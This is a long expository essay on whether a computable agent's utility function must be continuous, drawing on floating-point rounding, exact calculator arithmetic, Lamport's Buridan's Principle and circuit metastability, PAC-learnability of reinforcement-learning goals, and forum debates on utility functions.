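Every function on a finite set of numbers is continuous. Such a set has a smallest gap between two of its members, so any machine number closer to 1 than that gap is 1, and the function's value is the same. Every such function is also computable, because a program can contain a table of its values. The one-line program and a program for the step utility are therefore both consistent with the theorem. If an agent's inputs are all machine numbers, the conclusion of Lopez's argument is trivially true, because every utility function on those inputs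 is continuous.

Neither program computes the corresponding function of real numbers, because the computer has to round results to machine numbers. The numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have no finite binary expansions, so a computer stores numbers slightly above 0.1 and 0.2 and slightly below 0.3. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes out as 2^-54, or about 0.00000000000000006, and the one-line program returns 0 when it should return 1. Conversely, adding 1 to 10^-20 and then subtracting 1 gives exactly 0, so the program returns 1 when it should return 0.

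The step utility fails in the same way. Suppose a driver pours ten portions of 0.1 litres into an empty tank, and a program adds them up one at a time. The total comes out as 0.9999999999999999, so the program assigns utility 0 to a full litre. If utility instead equals the amount up to 1 litre and stays at 1 after that, the same rounding error changes it by only about 10^-16. Whether utility jumps or slopes still matters in practice, even though both functions are continuous on the machine numbers.

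Rounding can also spoil the calculation of a continuous function. Escardó repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x), starting from 0.671875, which a computer can store exactly. After 60 steps, a program gives about 0.935 in single precision, which uses 32 binary digits, and about 0.929 in double precision. The correct value is about 0.315, so the closeness of the two results is a coincidence. Each step can multiply an error by up to 4, so a tiny rounding error soon affects the first digit. A program that computes with signed digits, and obtains more of them as needed, finds six correct decimal places in a fraction of a second.

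### Exact arithmetic in a calculator

*Towards an API for the Real Numbers* (Boehm, 2020) describes the exact arithmetic in Google's Android calculator, which by then had been installed over 500 million times. The calculator represents a real number as a program that takes an error tolerance and returns a fraction within that tolerance of the number. Such a program is essentially a name of the number. Users can scroll through as many correct digits as they like.

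In the plain version of this method, a test of whether 4 equals 4 never ends. Dividing by 0 also runs forever, because the program keeps computing digits until it finds a nonzero one. An agent with the step utility would almost never face an exact tie if its fuel came in random amounts, but exact ties are common in calculator arithmetic. For example, $7.23 plus $4.13 is exactly $11.36. Users of an earlier version of the calculator complained about whole numbers followed by endless zeros.

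Boehm's solution attaches a symbolic label to a number whenever possible. The software stores each number as a fraction multiplied by a real factor, and the label might identify that factor as π, √2 or e^3. If two numbers have the same label, the program can usually compare their fractions. If the labels differ, a theorem from number theory may guarantee that the numbers differ too. For example, π is irrational, so it can't equal 355/113. The program can then safely compare their digits until it finds a difference, which is in the seventh decimal place.

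Before comparing two numbers, the program can check whether these rules guarantee that the comparison will finish. If they don't, it can compare the numbers to within a tolerance instead. The calculator correctly displays ln(e^2) as 2, and sin 65° − sin 115° as 0. It can't determine that π^2 − π^2 is 0, because its labels don't cover π^2. It also sets a time limit on calculations, since some might never finish.

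Even a guarantee that the digits will eventually differ may be useless in practice. Boehm's example is 1 − e^(−e^1000), which is slightly less than 1. To distinguish it from 1, a program would have to compute far more digits than there are atoms in the universe.

### A zero test that depends on an unproved conjecture

The proof from the halting problem shows that no program can compare all computable real numbers, but it uses numbers that nobody can enter on an ordinary calculator. Boehm therefore asks only whether a program can decide equality for numbers built from whole numbers using arithmetic, square roots, trigonometric functions, exponentials and logarithms.

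Daniel Richardson's method for testing whether a number of this kind is 0 runs two searches in parallel, as Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*. One search computes the number more and more precisely, and stops if it proves that the number is not 0. The other looks for relations between the logarithms and exponents in the formula that would let algebra reduce the formula to 0.

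Suppose the formula is √2 − e^((ln 2)/2). The first search never ends, because the formula equals 0. But the second search can find that the exponent is half of ln 2. The program can then replace the exponential with √2, and the formula becomes √2 − √2.

Any answer the method gives is correct, but the guarantee that it always gives one depends on Schanuel's conjecture, which dates from the 1960s. The conjecture is about any k numbers whose whole-number multiples add up to 0 only when every multiplier is 0. It is that if the exponential of each number is added to the list, the enlarged list contains k numbers that together satisfy no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, except equations that hold for all numbers.

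In effect, the conjecture rules out unexplained coincidences between exponentials and logarithms. If it is false, Richardson's method might run forever on a formula that equals 0 for no reason the second search can find. Karimov and colleagues report that leading number theorists of the 1970s thought the conjecture was very likely true but extremely hard to prove. It implies that no nontrivial polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients connects e and π, but nobody has yet proved even that.

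If the conjecture is true, an agent that receives amounts as calculator formulas can compute the step utility of each one, because a formula is a kind of exact code. Boehm knew of no software that used the full method, and did not expect it to be practical. The argument for the method would also fail if the formulas could include one more function, such as the gamma function.

### Why a physical decision can take too long

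A calculator receives digital input, but a fuel gauge starts from a physical quantity, such as a voltage. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, argues that no device can always turn a quantity with a continuous range into a yes-or-no decision within a fixed time. The title refers to the old problem of Buridan's ass, which starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

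Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and the ass starts at position x. At time t, its position is A(x). If it starts at a bale it stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If the laws of physics make A continuous, A must take every value between 0 and 1. Some starting positions therefore leave the ass between the bales at time t, even if t is long enough for it to starve.

The argument doesn't depend on how the ass decides, so giving it an extra rule doesn't help. If the rule is to go left whenever it is undecided, the ass has to decide whether it is undecided. Random vibrations don't remove the problem either, because they can push the ass into a position where it would starve as easily as out of one.

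A device can avoid the problem only by allowing intermediate outcomes or by giving up the time limit. Lamport considers a driver heading towards a tree who must pass it on the left or the right. If the driver cannot stop, some approaches end in a crash. If the driver can slow down and stop, a crash is avoidable, but choosing a side may take arbitrarily long. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017) derives a similar principle from a mathematical definition of a device's continuous behaviour.

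Lamport's principle also covers cases where either decision would be fine, so it applies to the tolerant tests described earlier. A program always finishes these tests after reading a fixed number of members of a name, and it can finish on time because it receives each member as a fraction. A sensor has to choose that fraction based on a continuous voltage, which is itself a discrete decision that can take too long. Computable analysis avoids the difficulty by letting the program wait as long as necessary for the next member.

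Lamport's argument depends on physics rather than on the limits of Turing machines, so it would also apply to a more powerful computer. It assumes that a system's later state depends continuously on its earlier state. Quantum measurements might be an exception, since they can have discrete results. Lamport doubts that they avoid the problem and analyses one device to support this view, but has no general proof.

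The principle also applies to agents with continuous utility functions. Suppose a driver must either cross a railway line before a train arrives or wait for it to pass. For some arrival time, crossing and waiting may be equally good. If the utility function is continuous, choosing the slightly worse option near that time loses little utility, but hesitating on the tracks could still be fatal. The physical evidence therefore shows a difficulty in choosing between separate actions that a continuous utility function does not remove.

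### Undecided circuits in computers

Lamport's principle causes problems in computer design. When a device such as a keyboard needs attention, it changes the voltage of a signal called an interrupt flag, and the computer checks the flag at every instruction. Suppose 0 volts represents a 0 and 5 volts represents a 1. If the computer checks while the voltage is changing, a wire may end up at 2.5 volts. Some circuits might then treat it as a 0 and others as a 1, with unpredictable results. Engineers call this metastability. According to Lamport, they overlooked it for years because they didn't believe binary circuits could produce a value halfway between 0 and 1.

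A computer normally avoids this difficulty when it reads its own memory. It waits until each voltage is within one of two separate ranges, so the decision does not depend on a continuous range of inputs. The difficulty arises when the computer receives signals whose timing it does not control or converts a continuous quantity into digits.

Waiting longer makes failure less likely. When a circuit is close to the balance point between 0 and 1, its distance from that point grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each interval of some fixed length τ. To remain undecided for a time t, the circuit must start within a range proportional to e^(−t/τ). Lamport likewise notes that in a well-designed circuit, the probability of indecision falls exponentially with time.

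This leads to the standard formula for the average time between failures of a synchronizer, a circuit that receives signals from outside the computer's clock:

Average time between failures = e^(t/τ) / (W × f × d)

Here f is the number of clock ticks per second, d is the number of incoming signals per second, and W is the length of the period around each tick when a change of signal can leave the circuit undecided. If signals arrive at random times, W × f × d of them arrive in such periods each second. A fraction e^(−t/τ) of those are still unresolved after time t.

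Suppose the clock ticks 100 million times a second and a million signals arrive each second. Let W be 0.1 nanoseconds and τ be 0.5 nanoseconds, where a nanosecond is a billionth of a second. About 10,000 signals a second then arrive at a bad moment. If the computer waits one clock cycle, which is 10 nanoseconds, a failure occurs about every 13 hours. If it waits two cycles, the average time between failures rises to about 750,000 years.

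An agent can therefore use a sharp threshold very reliably, but if it has a strict deadline, it can't guarantee that it will never fail.

### Which goals a program can learn

An agent that learns by trial and error faces another limit, because it doesn't know in advance how its environment works. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) studied how this affects the goals that a program can learn to pursue. A reinforcement-learning program tries actions, observes what happens, and uses the results to find a good policy. In their theory, a goal is a bounded utility function on histories, which are endless sequences of states and actions.

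The environment has finitely many states and actions. Each action leads to the next state with a fixed probability, which the learner doesn't know. During training, the learner can take an action or return to the starting state. After training, it outputs a policy.

A goal is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a learner can find a near-best policy with high probability after some number of training steps. For example, we might require a 95% chance that the policy's expected utility is within 0.01 of the best possible. The number of steps needed may depend on the required probability and accuracy and on the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

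Yang and colleagues prove that every continuous goal is PAC-learnable if we count only training steps and ignore the difficulty of computing the utility.

1. Because each step has finitely many possibilities, continuity gives a number H such that the first H steps of any history determine its utility to within a chosen error.
2. We replace each history's utility with the utility of a history that has the same first H steps and then repeats one fixed state and action forever. This changes the utility by no more than the chosen error.
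3. The new goal depends on only H steps. We treat every possible history of up to H steps as a separate state, and give the reward at the end.
4. An existing algorithm can learn goals of this kind, and a near-best policy for the new goal is also near-best for the original one.

If the goal is computable, a program can carry out the whole procedure. To find H, it tries longer and longer beginnings until the utility program can compute a good enough estimate from every beginning of that length.

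The procedure can be extremely slow. Suppose utility is 0.9^t if the agent first reaches its destination at step t, and 0 if it never does. The first 44 steps determine this utility to within 0.01. With only two states and two actions, each step has four possibilities, so there are about 3 × 10^26 possible sequences of 44 steps. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition, so a PAC-learnable goal may still require far more computation than any practical computer can do.

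### Goals without a deadline

Researchers sometimes express an agent's goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules such as "eventually reach the exit" or "never touch the lava". Yang and colleagues reported in 2022 that such a goal is PAC-learnable only if it is finitary, meaning that we can always tell after some fixed number of steps whether the agent has achieved it. "Reach the exit within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the exit" is not. A yes-or-no goal in these environments is finitary exactly when it is continuous.

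A simple environment shows why "eventually" is a problem in an agent's goal. An agent must choose one of two rooms and stay there. In the first room, a door to the exit opens with a small probability p > 0 at each step. In the second, it never opens. The agent eventually reaches the exit with probability 1 in the first room, however small p is, and with probability 0 in the second.

No fixed number of training steps is always enough for the learner to choose reliably between the rooms. If p is one in a billion, for example, the chance that the learner ever sees the door open during a million steps is at most one in a thousand. If it doesn't, both rooms look exactly the same, and no method of choosing between them can be reliable. For any other fixed number of steps, a small enough p causes the same problem. More computing power would not help, because the learner is missing information about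 p.

If reaching the exit at step t has utility 0.9^t instead, the learner may still choose the wrong room, but the loss is negligible. With p at one in a billion, even the better room has an expected utility of only about 0.00000001.

Several research groups had reported that their algorithms learned good behaviour for goals in linear temporal logic from finitely many samples. Success in particular environments doesn't contradict this theorem, which concerns a number of samples that is enough for every environment of a given size. Yang and colleagues also point out that these algorithms optimize a substitute for the original goal. The substitute has extra settings, such as discount factors, and its best policy matches the best policy for the original goal only as those settings approach a limit.

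One example from Yang and colleagues is a method that Bozkurt and colleagues published in 2020. In the two-room environment, it multiplies the value of reaching the exit by a discount factor at every step before the door opens. If p is 0.001, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the better room worth only about 0.009. A discount factor of 0.99999 makes it worth about 0.99, close to the original value of 1. But for any fixed discount factor, a small enough p makes the better room nearly worthless again. Yang and colleagues prove that the discounted objective is PAC-learnable, but this doesn't guarantee a good policy for the original goal.

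They also prove that a goal is PAC-learnable if its "eventually" can expire at random. For example, each day might bring a 10% chance that pressing Demski's button no longer counts. After 44 days, the chance that the goal is still open is less than 1%, so later days hardly matter. This makes the goal continuous, but it also permits a small chance of failure that the original goal would not.

An agent can still pursue some discontinuous goals. Demski's agent knows that it can press the button, so it can press it on the first day without learning anything. Some discontinuous goals are even PAC-learnable. Yang and colleagues describe a utility that is 0 for the one history abaabaaab..., in which each run of a's is longer than the last, and 1 for every other history. No policy in their setting produces that exact history with positive probability, so every policy has expected utility 1 and there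 is nothing to learn. They know of no goal in the earlier literature with this pattern.

Their theorem gives designers a reason to choose continuous goals, because such goals come with a guarantee that holds in every finite environment. Lopez instead claims that designers have no choice.

### Classifiers and quantization

Many learning programs are classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. The step utility is a simple classifier with the labels 0 and 1, and no program that reads names can compute it.

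Classifying images raises the same problem if the brightness of each pixel can be any real number in some range. If we gradually fade a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and every picture along the way must receive exactly one of the two labels, the label has to jump somewhere. Brattka gives the geometric example of determining whether a point lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains a given set of points. At the edge of the shape, an arbitrarily small movement can change the answer.

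In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning: From Theoretical Limits to Practical Feasibility through Quantization*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) address the same problem for the networks that now do most image classification. Quantization restricts numbers to a finite set of values, such as 256 levels of brightness. There are then only finitely many images of a given size, so every way of labelling them can in principle be computed from a table.

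The classifier can be exact for stored images without being an exact function of the original scene, because quantizing the scene still involves a jump. Suppose a camera must round a brightness of 127.4999 to 127 and one of 127.5001 to 128. No program can do this rounding from names, because the result jumps at 127.5. If the camera may return either level near the midpoint, the rounding is a tolerant test, and the classifier's label can depend on which level the camera returns. A camera that must deliver each image on time is also subject to Lamport's principle.

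A typical network computes a continuous score for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. If the network's settings are computable, a program can compute these scores from names to any desired accuracy. But it can't always determine which label has the highest score, because two scores may be equal.

An agent can calculate a continuous score and still use it to make a sharp choice. Suppose a network's score for "enough fuel" is 1/(1 + e^(−1000(a − 1))), where a is the amount in litres. The score is about 0.00005 at 0.99 litres, 0.5 at 1 litre and 0.99995 at 1.01 litres. An agent that uses this score as its utility has a continuous utility function, but one that assigns utility 1 when the score is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise has the step utility.

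### What tests near a threshold can establish

A finite set of tests may be unable to distinguish an agent whose utility jumps at 1 litre from one whose utility rises steeply but continuously there. Suppose researchers test an agent on 1,000 random amounts between 0 and 2 litres. On average, the closest tested amounts on either side of 1 litre are about 0.004 litres apart. If the agent gives utility 0 to every tested amount below this gap and utility 1 to every tested amount above it, the results fit a jump at 1 litre, a jump elsewhere in the gap, or a steep continuous slope across it. With a million amounts, the average gap shrinks to about 0.000004 litres, but a steeper slope would still fit.

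Testing exactly 1 litre does not solve the problem, because any measurement has some error and the researchers can't confirm that they supplied exactly 1 litre and not slightly less.

Research on human decisions provides a similar example. In a note about *Buridan's Principle* (1984), Lamport describes a psychology paper on how long people take to choose between two nearly equal options. The paper's formula predicted that the time would grow without limit as the difference approached 0, and the data fitted it perfectly. But the author drew a bounded curve through the data and never mentioned the discrepancy. Measurements at finitely many nonzero differences are compatible with both curves, so they can neither confirm nor refute Lamport's principle.

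If the inputs are machine numbers, researchers could in principle test all of them. Boehm estimates that checking a mathematical function on every single-precision input would take about 1,200 hours on one processor core, at a millisecond per input. At the same speed, testing every double-precision input would take more than 500 million years. But anyone who can read the agent's code can check whether its threshold test is "at least 1" or "more than 1". That test determines the utility of the stored number 1, which may represent any real amount within about 10^-16 litres of it.

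## The philosophical argument about agents that run on computers

Reading an agent's code can show where its utility jumps only if the code contains a utility function, and many programs that make choices don't contain one. A thermostat turns the heating on below 18 degrees, but its program doesn't assign a utility to a room at 17 degrees. Lopez's second premise, that an agent with a utility function computes it, is therefore plausible for some agents and doubtful for others.

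### Stored and ascribed utility functions

The LessWrong post *agi will have learnt utility functions* describes an agent for which the premise is clearly true. A world model proposes plans and simulates the likely future under each one. Another component, the utility function, gives each simulated future a number, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest number. The agent stores and runs this function, so the function is computable on the inputs it receives if it always finishes.

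An observer can also ascribe a utility function to an agent because its choices fit one. In *A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild calls this the behaviourist view of utility. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage held that people behave as if they calculated expected utilities, and they judged this claim only by the accuracy of its predictions. The decision theorist James M. Joyce wrote that no sensible person should propose maximising expected utility as a procedure for making decisions. He thought it enough that a third party who knows the agent's preferences could represent those preferences as maximising expected utility. Mentalists treat utilities as real features of a mind. But even David Lewis, whom Lopez-Wild counts as a mentalist, thought it very unlikely that a real person could store functions with so much information.

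Predictions about AI are often about ascribed utility. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, another forum post, lists as separate hypotheses that the first artificial general intelligence will behave as if it maximises some utility function, and that AI will behave more and more this way as it moves well beyond human ability. Both could be true of machines that store no utility function.

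Lopez-Wild defines a computable agent as one whose probability and utility functions are computable. This makes the argument's second premise true by definition, but the first premise then has to mean more than that the agent runs on a computer. Lopez-Wild argues that humans, other animals and existing algorithms are most likely computable agents, because a Turing machine could do any reasoning they can do. That is a good reason to think their choices are computable, but it supports a conclusion about their utilities only if computable choices require computable utilities.

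### Whether computable choices require a computable utility function

A program that runs on an ordinary laptop can maximise an uncomputable utility function. For any program that chooses an action at each time step based on its observations so far, an observer can give utility 1 to every history in which the program follows its code forever, and 0 to every other history. Following the code is then the best policy in any environment. This utility function is discontinuous, because any finite history in which the program has followed its code could continue with a deviation. It is also uncomputable, because nobody reading the history can ever confirm that no deviation will come.

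The observer could instead give utility 1 − 2^-t to a history whose first deviation comes at step t, and 1 to a history with no deviation. The program's behaviour is still the best policy, but this function is continuous and computable. The first ten steps determine it to within 0.001.

Critics object that such functions can't be used to predict what an agent does, because the observer has to find out what it does before giving that behaviour the highest utility. The objection is fair, but it applies to the continuous function as well as the discontinuous one. If any function that fits the behaviour counts, every program has one of each, so we learn nothing about the agent from Lopez's conclusion.

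If the agent has to choose between lotteries, fewer utility functions represent its preferences. Suppose it receives amounts and probabilities as fractions and can decide between any two lotteries. An observer who can run its program can then compute its utilities by comparing outcomes with mixtures of a good outcome and a bad one, much as in Lopez-Wild's theorem. Computable choices therefore require a computable utility function, up to the choice of zero and unit. But that function can be discontinuous, like the step utility, which jumps at 1 litre and which a program can still compute from fractions.

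If the agent instead reads names and can confirm all its strict preferences from finitely many readings, its utility function must be continuous. But that ability is a much stronger condition than running on a computer, and it rules out jumps by itself. The argument needs this condition, and Lopez did not state it.

A computable utility function doesn't guarantee a computable agent. AIXI's discounted reward is computable, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that AIXI itself is not.

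### Pursuing a goal without evaluating it

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski imagines a defender of computable utility asking what it would mean for a computable agent to have uncomputable preferences. The worry is that an agent can't use a utility function it can't calculate. This would be true if the agent could only try out options and check the utility of each.

A commenter replied that people rarely make decisions this way. A general can't calculate the probability of winning a war from all the available information, but can tell that some actions make victory more likely. Company managers weigh the costs and benefits of a decision without estimating the company's total profit. Someone who sees a $100 bill on the ground can pick it up before deciding what to spend it on.

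An agent with the step utility can do the same. Suppose the agent can't measure tank A exactly, but knows that tank B holds 0.1 litres more. The step utility never decreases as the amount rises, so the agent can prove that B is at least as good without knowing the utility of either tank. If it has no such proof, it can estimate the chance that each tank holds at least 1 litre. Neither method requires the agent to find out whether an amount is exactly 1 litre.

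Demski answered that an agent must acquire its shortcuts somehow. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, learns to judge unfinished positions through feedback, and someone or something must evaluate utility at some point to provide that feedback. An agent might therefore still need to compute the utility of completely specified outcomes.

This is a reasonable point about games that end, but feedback on some outcomes can be enough. A program could learn roughly where the step utility's threshold lies from results at 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 2 litres, without learning the result at exactly 1 litre. For Demski's button, feedback can show that the agent has pressed it but not that the agent never will. A learner would therefore have to get that part of the goal another way, such as from a person's instructions.

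Some defenders of computable utility instead argue that an agent's judgements determine its utility function, and that a computer can't think uncomputable thoughts. But a short, ordinary thought can define an uncomputable function. For example, a program can store and reason about the sentence "I want someone to press this button eventually", even though no program can compute the resulting utility for every history.

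### Valuing what programs do

A commenter on *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* proposed a simpler example than the button, in which an agent sees the source code of a running machine and gains 2 units of utility if the machine ever halts. The commenter thought this was a sensible goal and that requiring utility to be computable was too strict. In their view, it would be enough if a program could list better and better lower bounds on the utility.

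A critic replied that a machine halting could also reduce utility, in which case lower bounds would not be enough. The same reasoning would then justify any limit-computable utility function, meaning one that a program can approximate with guesses that converge at an unknown rate. The critic did not think it obvious that such functions were legitimate.

The disagreement was about where the uncomputability comes from. The proposer distinguished the function that takes a machine to its outcome, such as "prints 7" or "never halts", from the function that takes an outcome to its utility. He or she thought only the first was uncomputable, because it is usually easier to know how much we like an outcome than which action produces it. In Go, for example, a person can check whether a finished game is a win, but may struggle to find a move that keeps a winning strategy.

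The critic thought that the first function should be computable, because a computer can run a program. If "never halts" is a possible outcome, it should appear as an endless series of reports that the machine is still running. But then the utility function has to be discontinuous, because the machine might halt after any number of such reports.

Both accepted that the combined function, from machines to utilities, is uncomputable. This follows from an extension of Rice's theorem. By the original theorem, no program can decide from a program's text whether it has a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. The extension is that a computable function from programs to real numbers must be constant if it depends only on what the programs do.

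To prove this, suppose such a function V is computable and not constant. Let v be its value for programs that never halt and print nothing, and let Q be a program with a different value. For any machine M, write a program that first runs M silently and then, if M halts, does whatever Q does. This program has value v if M never halts and the same value as Q if M halts. Computing V to within a third of the difference between these two values would therefore tell us whether M halts, which no program can do for every M.

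Both ways of dividing the function are consistent, but the proposer's version makes the utility function look easier than the agent's problem is. A table can assign utilities to "halts" and "never halts", just as it can to "pressed" and "not pressed", but the agent still needs the combined function to evaluate an action exactly. The comparison with Go is also imperfect. If the rules forbid repeated positions, a program could in principle find a winning move by examining every possible game, so the only difficulty is the amount of computation.

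The critic asked why anyone would assign utilities to machines. The proposer had in mind an agent outside a universe, whose actions determine which program that universe runs. Someone could also build a device today that pays a bitcoin into a wallet if a given program halts. But a payment after the owner's death would be of little use to the owner. If the owner cares only about payments within the next 100 years, running the program for that long is enough to compute the utility, and the discontinuity disappears.

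For the general case, the proposer suggested logical induction, which would produce a sequence of predictions about the utility of each machine's output. The predictions for a machine that halts eventually reach the correct utility, and the predictions for a machine that runs forever converge to some number between 0 and 1. If it is easy to prove that two machines have the same output, their predictions converge to the same number. An agent could stop at any stage and choose the machine with the highest predicted utility. However, this doesn't compute the utility, and the agent may not know how far its current prediction is from the truth. The proposer was unsure whether logical induction would avoid the procrastination paradox.

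### Achmiz's objections

In the comments under *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Achmiz asked Lopez whether humans are computable. If they aren't, it is possible to build an uncomputable agent. If they are, Lopez's argument applies to humans as well as machines.

Lopez could accept the second possibility and say that humans have continuous utility functions too. An argument isn't wrong just because it applies to more cases than Lopez mentioned. People who claim to care about an exact threshold may not have thought about amounts a billionth of a litre below it. But applying the argument to humans makes the second premise harder to believe, because there is little reason to think that people store a utility function. Achmiz said elsewhere in the thread that none of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms reliably describes human behaviour. If humans have no utility function, Lopez's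 argument doesn't apply to them.

Even if human brains could do things that no computer can, it would make little difference to the fuel example. By the proof from names, a person whose brain could solve the halting problem still could not tell from ever finer measurements that a tank held exactly 1 litre.

Achmiz also asked why the argument should lead us to build agents with continuous preferences rather than agents without utility functions. *Against utility functions*, an earlier forum discussion, similarly suggests that giving an AI a utility function may not be the best way to get what we want from it, and that AIs with utility functions may generally be more dangerous than some kinds of AI without them.

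This limits the importance of Lopez's claim but doesn't contradict it, since Lopez claimed only that utility functions will be continuous to the extent that agents use them. Exact thresholds are still a problem for agents without a utility function. A program with the rule "drive if there is at least 1 litre, otherwise wait" can't apply the rule to every name, so its designer still has to choose a tolerant rule or provide exact codes.

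The most serious objection is that a limit on computation is not a reason to prefer one thing over another. Achmiz asked why, even if violating the continuity axiom led to an uncomputable utility function, that would be a reason to obey it.

A defender could reply that rationality can't require the impossible. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* uses a similar idea to argue that bounded agents should have countably additive degrees of belief. But this principle at most excuses an agent from computing the step utility exactly. It doesn't show that the agent is wrong to care about having 1 litre. If the driver's car needs a full litre to get home, then 0.999 litres is not enough, even if the fuel gauge can't measure the difference.

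Joyce's view supports Achmiz. If expected utility is a standard for judging choices rather than a method for making them, an agent can meet or fall short of the standard without being able to calculate expected utility. A computational limit is a better reason for a designer to give a machine a continuous substitute for a goal. The designer can then guarantee how accurately the machine will evaluate the substitute, and still judge the results by the original goal.

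### Deliberating forever

Lopez suggested that someone might exploit an agent that deliberates forever at a jump, but gave no worked example, so it is worth trying to construct one.

Suppose a rival gives the agent exactly 1 litre of fuel and takes its other possessions while the agent is still measuring the fuel. The rival succeeds only if the agent does nothing else until it knows the utility of its present situation. A sensible agent would compare its available actions, and it can protect its possessions without knowing whether it has a full litre.

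The rival also has to supply a very precise amount. Suppose the rival aims for 1 litre, but the actual amount is equally likely to be anywhere within 0.001 litres of that. The agent needs more than 30 members of the name only if the amount is within 2^-29 litres of 1 litre, and the chance of that is about 2 in a million. Evaporation could also soon end the delay. A rival that controls the agent's readings has an easier task, since it can send the reading 1 for as long as it likes without supplying any fuel.

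The agent can avoid waiting forever by setting a limit. For example, it could treat an amount as a full litre if it finds no shortage in 30 members. But the rival can then exploit the limit instead. Suppose the agent has a ticket for a fair coin toss that yields 2 litres or nothing, with an expected utility of 1/2. The rival offers to exchange it for a tank holding 1 − 2^-40 litres. The agent reads 30 members, finds no shortage, and makes the exchange, which leaves it with utility 0, a loss of 1/2.

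But an agent with a continuous utility function can lose in the same way. If its utility rises from 0 to 1 between 1 − 2^-50 litres and 1 litre, it cannot tell from 30 members that the rival's tank is worthless. This agent could avoid the loss by reading about 55 members, while no fixed number is always enough for the agent with the step utility. This difference matters only if the agent has time to read as many members as it needs.

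The agent with the step utility has consistent preferences and loses because of a mistaken measurement. Neither example is like Yudkowsky's pizza buyer, who has circular preferences and so pays to end up with the same pizza. Lopez's suggestion therefore shows that some ways of programming the agent are risky, but not that its preferences are irrational.

### Uncertainty about the amount

An agent that can't measure its fuel exactly can still calculate the chance that it has enough. Suppose its belief about the amount is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its expected step utility is the probability that the amount is at least 1 litre:

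Expected step utility = 1 − Φ((1 − μ)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. If μ is 0.9 and σ is 0.1, the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, so the expected utility is 1 − Φ(1), or about 0.16. If μ is 1, the expected utility is 0.5 for any positive σ.

| Mean μ in litres | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
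| 0.9 | 0.16 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.16 | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.84 | Almost 1 |

The expected utility rises more steeply when σ is smaller, but it has no jump while σ is positive. With σ at 0.1, changing the mean by 0.001 litres changes the expected utility by at most about 0.004. A program that receives names of μ and a positive σ can compute the expected utility to any accuracy. The agent can therefore compare its options without evaluating the step utility at the true amount, if it accepts a tiny loss when they are almost equally good.

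The same agent can have a discontinuous stored utility function and a continuous ascribed one. Its code may contain the rule that 1 litre or more has utility 1 and less has utility 0. But if σ is always 0.1 and an observer treats the agent's estimate μ as the outcome, the agent's choices will fit the continuous function in the first column of the table. Of these two functions, Lopez's conclusion is true only of the observer's.

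This smoothing fails when the agent is certain. If μ is 1 and σ shrinks towards 0, the expected utility stays at 0.5, but a certain litre has utility 1. If μ is always one standard deviation below 1 litre, the expected utility stays at 0.16 as σ shrinks. Because these limits differ, no value assigned to a certain litre would make the function continuous there.

It also fails if the agent gives a positive probability to exactly 1 litre. Suppose a canister has a 30% chance of containing exactly 1 litre and is otherwise empty. The expected utility is 0.3. If the canister instead has a 30% chance of containing even slightly less than 1 litre, the expected utility falls to 0. In general, a small change in the agent's belief can have a large effect on expected step utility only if the belief gives some probability to the threshold.

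Uncertainty helps less when the future is unending. In Kosoy's example, a device presses the button if a random program halts, and the agent can't compute its expected utility. This is true even though a program can efficiently generate random examples of these histories, as Kosoy notes in a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. The agent can calculate how little probability lies in a narrow range around the fuel threshold, but it has no computable way to find a day after which the remaining chance of a first button press is small enough to ignore.
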